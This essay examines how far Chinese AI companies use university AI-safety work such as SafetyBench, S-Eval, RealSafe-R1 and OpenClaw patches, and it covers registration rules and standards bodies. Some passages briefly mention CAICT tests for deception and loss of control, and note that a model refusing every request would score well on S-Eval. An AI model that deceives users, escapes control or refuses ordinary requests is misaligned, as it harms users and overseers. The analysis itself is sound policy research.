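Academics can also turn their methods into products themselves. RealAI, whose chief scientist is Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, sells safety testing, content filters and monitoring for AI systems already in use. Its researchers still publish with universities. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from RealAI and Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities, trained smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 examples of careful reasoning about risky requests. R1 wrote the examples itself, with instructions about when to refuse. Because the examples were in R1's own style, the smaller models became better at refusing without losing their ability to reason.

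This answers a commercial need, because a customer would not want a safer model that had become worse at its job, but that isn't evidence that any customer bought it. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that the AI company SenseTime signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, and that RealAI would not say how many customers it has. The agreement alone doesn't show which methods SenseTime received or whether they originated at a university.

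Companies like RealAI make adoption harder to trace. If RealAI sold a Tsinghua method to a bank, the bank's records would list it under RealAI's name, if at all. Counting the universities that companies mention would miss it and make academic work look less useful than it is.

| University work | Universities | Furthest documented point | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | Tsinghua | Zhipu's reported tests in 2024 and 2025 | Zhipu |
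| BeaverTails | Peking | Alibaba's reported tests of a safety filter | Alibaba |
| S-Eval | Zhejiang | Testing of several live models at an unnamed company | Its authors, including Alibaba staff |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Zhejiang | Training of a released model | Huawei and Zhejiang |
| OpenClaw framework and ClawAegis | Tsinghua | Joint authorship and a software release | Ant and Tsinghua |
| OpenClaw patch | Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing | A patch, with its use unconfirmed | AI Safety in China |
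| RealSafe-R1 | Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Beihang | Joint authorship with RealAI | Its authors |

None of this work is documented as part of a company's written safety procedure. The closest case is Zhipu, which has said publicly that it uses a service from NetEase, a company better known for games, to check models for dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu therefore used a well-known public benchmark from a university but relied on another company for a more serious check. NetEase's service may use academic methods, but this is unclear from Zhipu's statement.

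### What company reports name

Zhipu is the best example of a company that kept using a university benchmark. It reported SafetyBench results in *ChatGLM* (2024) and again a year later in *GLM-4.5*. But Zhipu had a connection to the university. Tsinghua's Huang Minlie co-wrote *ChatGLM*, according to the references in *ChineseSafe* (2024), another benchmark paper. Academics without such a connection might find it much harder to interest Zhipu in a test.

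In 2024 Zhipu used a Chinese version of SafetyBench that left out the most sensitive questions, because companies' online services tend to block them and the blocks would have distorted a comparison between models. The omitted questions were of the kind that regulators care about most, so Zhipu must have had another way to check them before it released a chatbot to the Chinese public.

The 2025 results suggest that the benchmark had some influence inside the company. GLM-4.5 scored 94% or more on ethics, mental health and physical health, but Zhipu acknowledged that it needed to improve on unfairness and bias and said it was still working on this. Unfairness and bias was also GPT-4's weakest category in 2023, when it scored 89% overall, according to *SafetyBench*, so the questions may be part of the problem. Zhipu could have reported only a good overall score, but it also published a weakness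 that a university test had found.

Zhipu's score for Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot, can't show that Moonshot uses SafetyBench, because Zhipu ran that test itself.

Alibaba used public benchmarks more broadly. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it claims that its safety filter had the best result on eight of 14 public English benchmarks. The filter has a strict mode, which treats controversial material as unsafe, and a loose mode, which lets it through. To calculate the filter's average score, Alibaba used whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Customers have to choose a mode before knowing what users will ask, so the average somewhat overstates how well the filter would work in use. The report is good evidence that academic datasets help Alibaba compare and advertise a product, but weaker evidence that they guided the design.

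DeepSeek was less specific. Its main statement on safety in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions open-source and in-house benchmarks but leaves the details to a supplement. DeepSeek rates R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, and says an additional "risk control system" raises it to a superior level. Anyone who runs the open model without that system gets only the moderate level, which helps explain why Huawei, China Unicom and RealAI each saw a use for a safer version.

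In-house tests compete with academic benchmarks because a company can build them around its own products. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes an internal test of how well the model answers questions using a search engine. On 96 questions that asked for an opinion or evaluation, the new model beat its predecessor 30 times, lost eight times and tied 58 times. A company that can set up such a comparison for helpfulness could do the same for safety, and would have little reason to disclose which academic papers it had borrowed from.

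These reports name at least two safety resources from Chinese universities, SafetyBench and BeaverTails. Both are fixed sets of questions or labelled answers, which academics can finish and publish quickly. If the claim about methods is right, companies should have little use for such work. But the gap between Zhipu's public scores and its checks before release suggests that a company may value a benchmark mainly because outsiders recognise it.

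### What academics gain from a company partner

A joint project with a company can give a professor things that a state grant does not, such as users' real questions, a model that isn't public, or Huawei's thousand chips. The money is often modest. The fund that Ant runs with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence provides 300,000 yuan a project, which would support a student or two but would hardly persuade a professor to spend years maintaining somebody else's software. State money can also support similar work, as when a Shenzhen city programme paid for ChineseSafe.

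How much a professor's career benefits depends on how the university classes the work. If it counts as applied research, a system in daily use ought to earn credit under the 2020 rules, but a promotion committee would still need proof of that use. S-Eval's paper would be easier to credit, because the committee could look it up in a minute. To confirm that the tool was in use, the committee would need a letter from the "industrial partner", and a company that wants to stay anonymous may be unwilling to write one.

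Patents are easier to verify than a company's private use of research, but a patent shows only that someone claimed an invention, not that a company wanted it. A contract proves that a company paid, but the company may have later ignored the advice it received. Technical standards are more promising because Chinese national standards usually name the people and organisations that drafted them, so a university that wanted to reward this work could easily check it.

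Standards may also be the most realistic way for academic research to enter companies' written procedures. In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up a working group on the subject. Its priorities for the year include agents and "guardrails", the filters and controls around a model. A professor's testing method that became part of a standard could reach every company that follows the standard.

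However, universities have no obvious control over that process. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab leads the group, and AI Safety in China lists his four deputies as holding posts at government agencies and state institutes. CAICT, where one of the deputies works, added tests for deception, loss of control and unsafe agents to its own benchmark in February 2026. A company that wants to please the industry ministry has good reason to prefer CAICT's test to one developed by a professor.

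### Why so little adoption is visible

Secrecy could account for much of the gap. SemiAnalysis found a matching safety result for only 31 of the 857 Chinese models it reviewed. If developers had tested a fifth of those models, about 171, with university benchmarks and published the results at the same rate, outsiders would see results for about six. The absence of a university's name from most company reports is therefore almost no evidence that companies don't use its work. RealAI's silence about its customers and CAICT's habit of publishing test results without company names are consistent with this.

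If companies do use little university safety work, the law is a more convincing reason than secrecy, which explains only why outsiders see little use. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to ChinaTalk, the main requirements are a safety report of more than 100 pages, at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories, and suitable answers to sensitive questions. Companies may have to run 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, some to check that the model doesn't refuse ordinary requests.

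Demand for safety services follows these rules. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino posed as a student with a new company and received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for help with registration. One seller promised to prepare the documents in 15 working days. The highest quote is just over a quarter of the cost of one 300,000-yuan research project. Companies need this help to launch, but they face no comparable deadline for understanding whether a model might deceive its users.

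According to ChinaTalk, regulators have shown little reaction when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of extreme risks. Many companies also build on open models that have already passed official review, which leaves them with less to do. Sellers of safety services predict a boom, which would benefit them. One of them, BotSmart, expects China's AI safety market to grow from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028. BotSmart gives the annual growth rate as 22.3%, but its market figures work out to about 28%, and Corvino doubts those figures.

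If weak demand is the main obstacle, companies should use more university safety work when officials start to worry about a new risk. OpenClaw is a rough test of this. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about it on 5 February 2026, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March. Tsinghua and Ant's paper also came out in March. This fits the idea that official concern creates demand, but OpenClaw's sudden popularity would have attracted both researchers and companies even without the warnings.

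A shortage of safety staff is a less convincing explanation for the largest companies. Alibaba had five people on the S-Eval paper, and Ant had at least seven on the OpenClaw paper. Companies with large teams may need universities less, since they can build their own tests and filters. A shortage is more plausible at small companies, which face the same registration rules as Alibaba but may have nobody who can repair a benchmark that no longer runs.

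Some methods also don't fit companies' needs. S-Eval's requests are all meant to be harmful, so a chatbot that refused everything would get an excellent score, and a company would need a separate test for the regulator's questions about ordinary requests. Simpler tools may be enough to comply with the law. Baidu's ErnieBot scored highest, at 80%, among the models S-Eval tested in Chinese, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was due to an outer filter that checks content and removes sensitive words. A company with such a filter may see little reason to retrain its model using a university's method.

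Academic incentives may deserve less of the blame if companies want little beyond what the regulator checks. In that case, a university that gave full credit for practical work would produce more tools, but companies might not use them. The rules for agents may change what companies want. Corvino expects regulators to hold companies liable for what their agents do, without listing every forbidden action in advance. A company could then no longer rely on a list of blocked words, and would have a much stronger reason to pay people who can find out how its agent fails.
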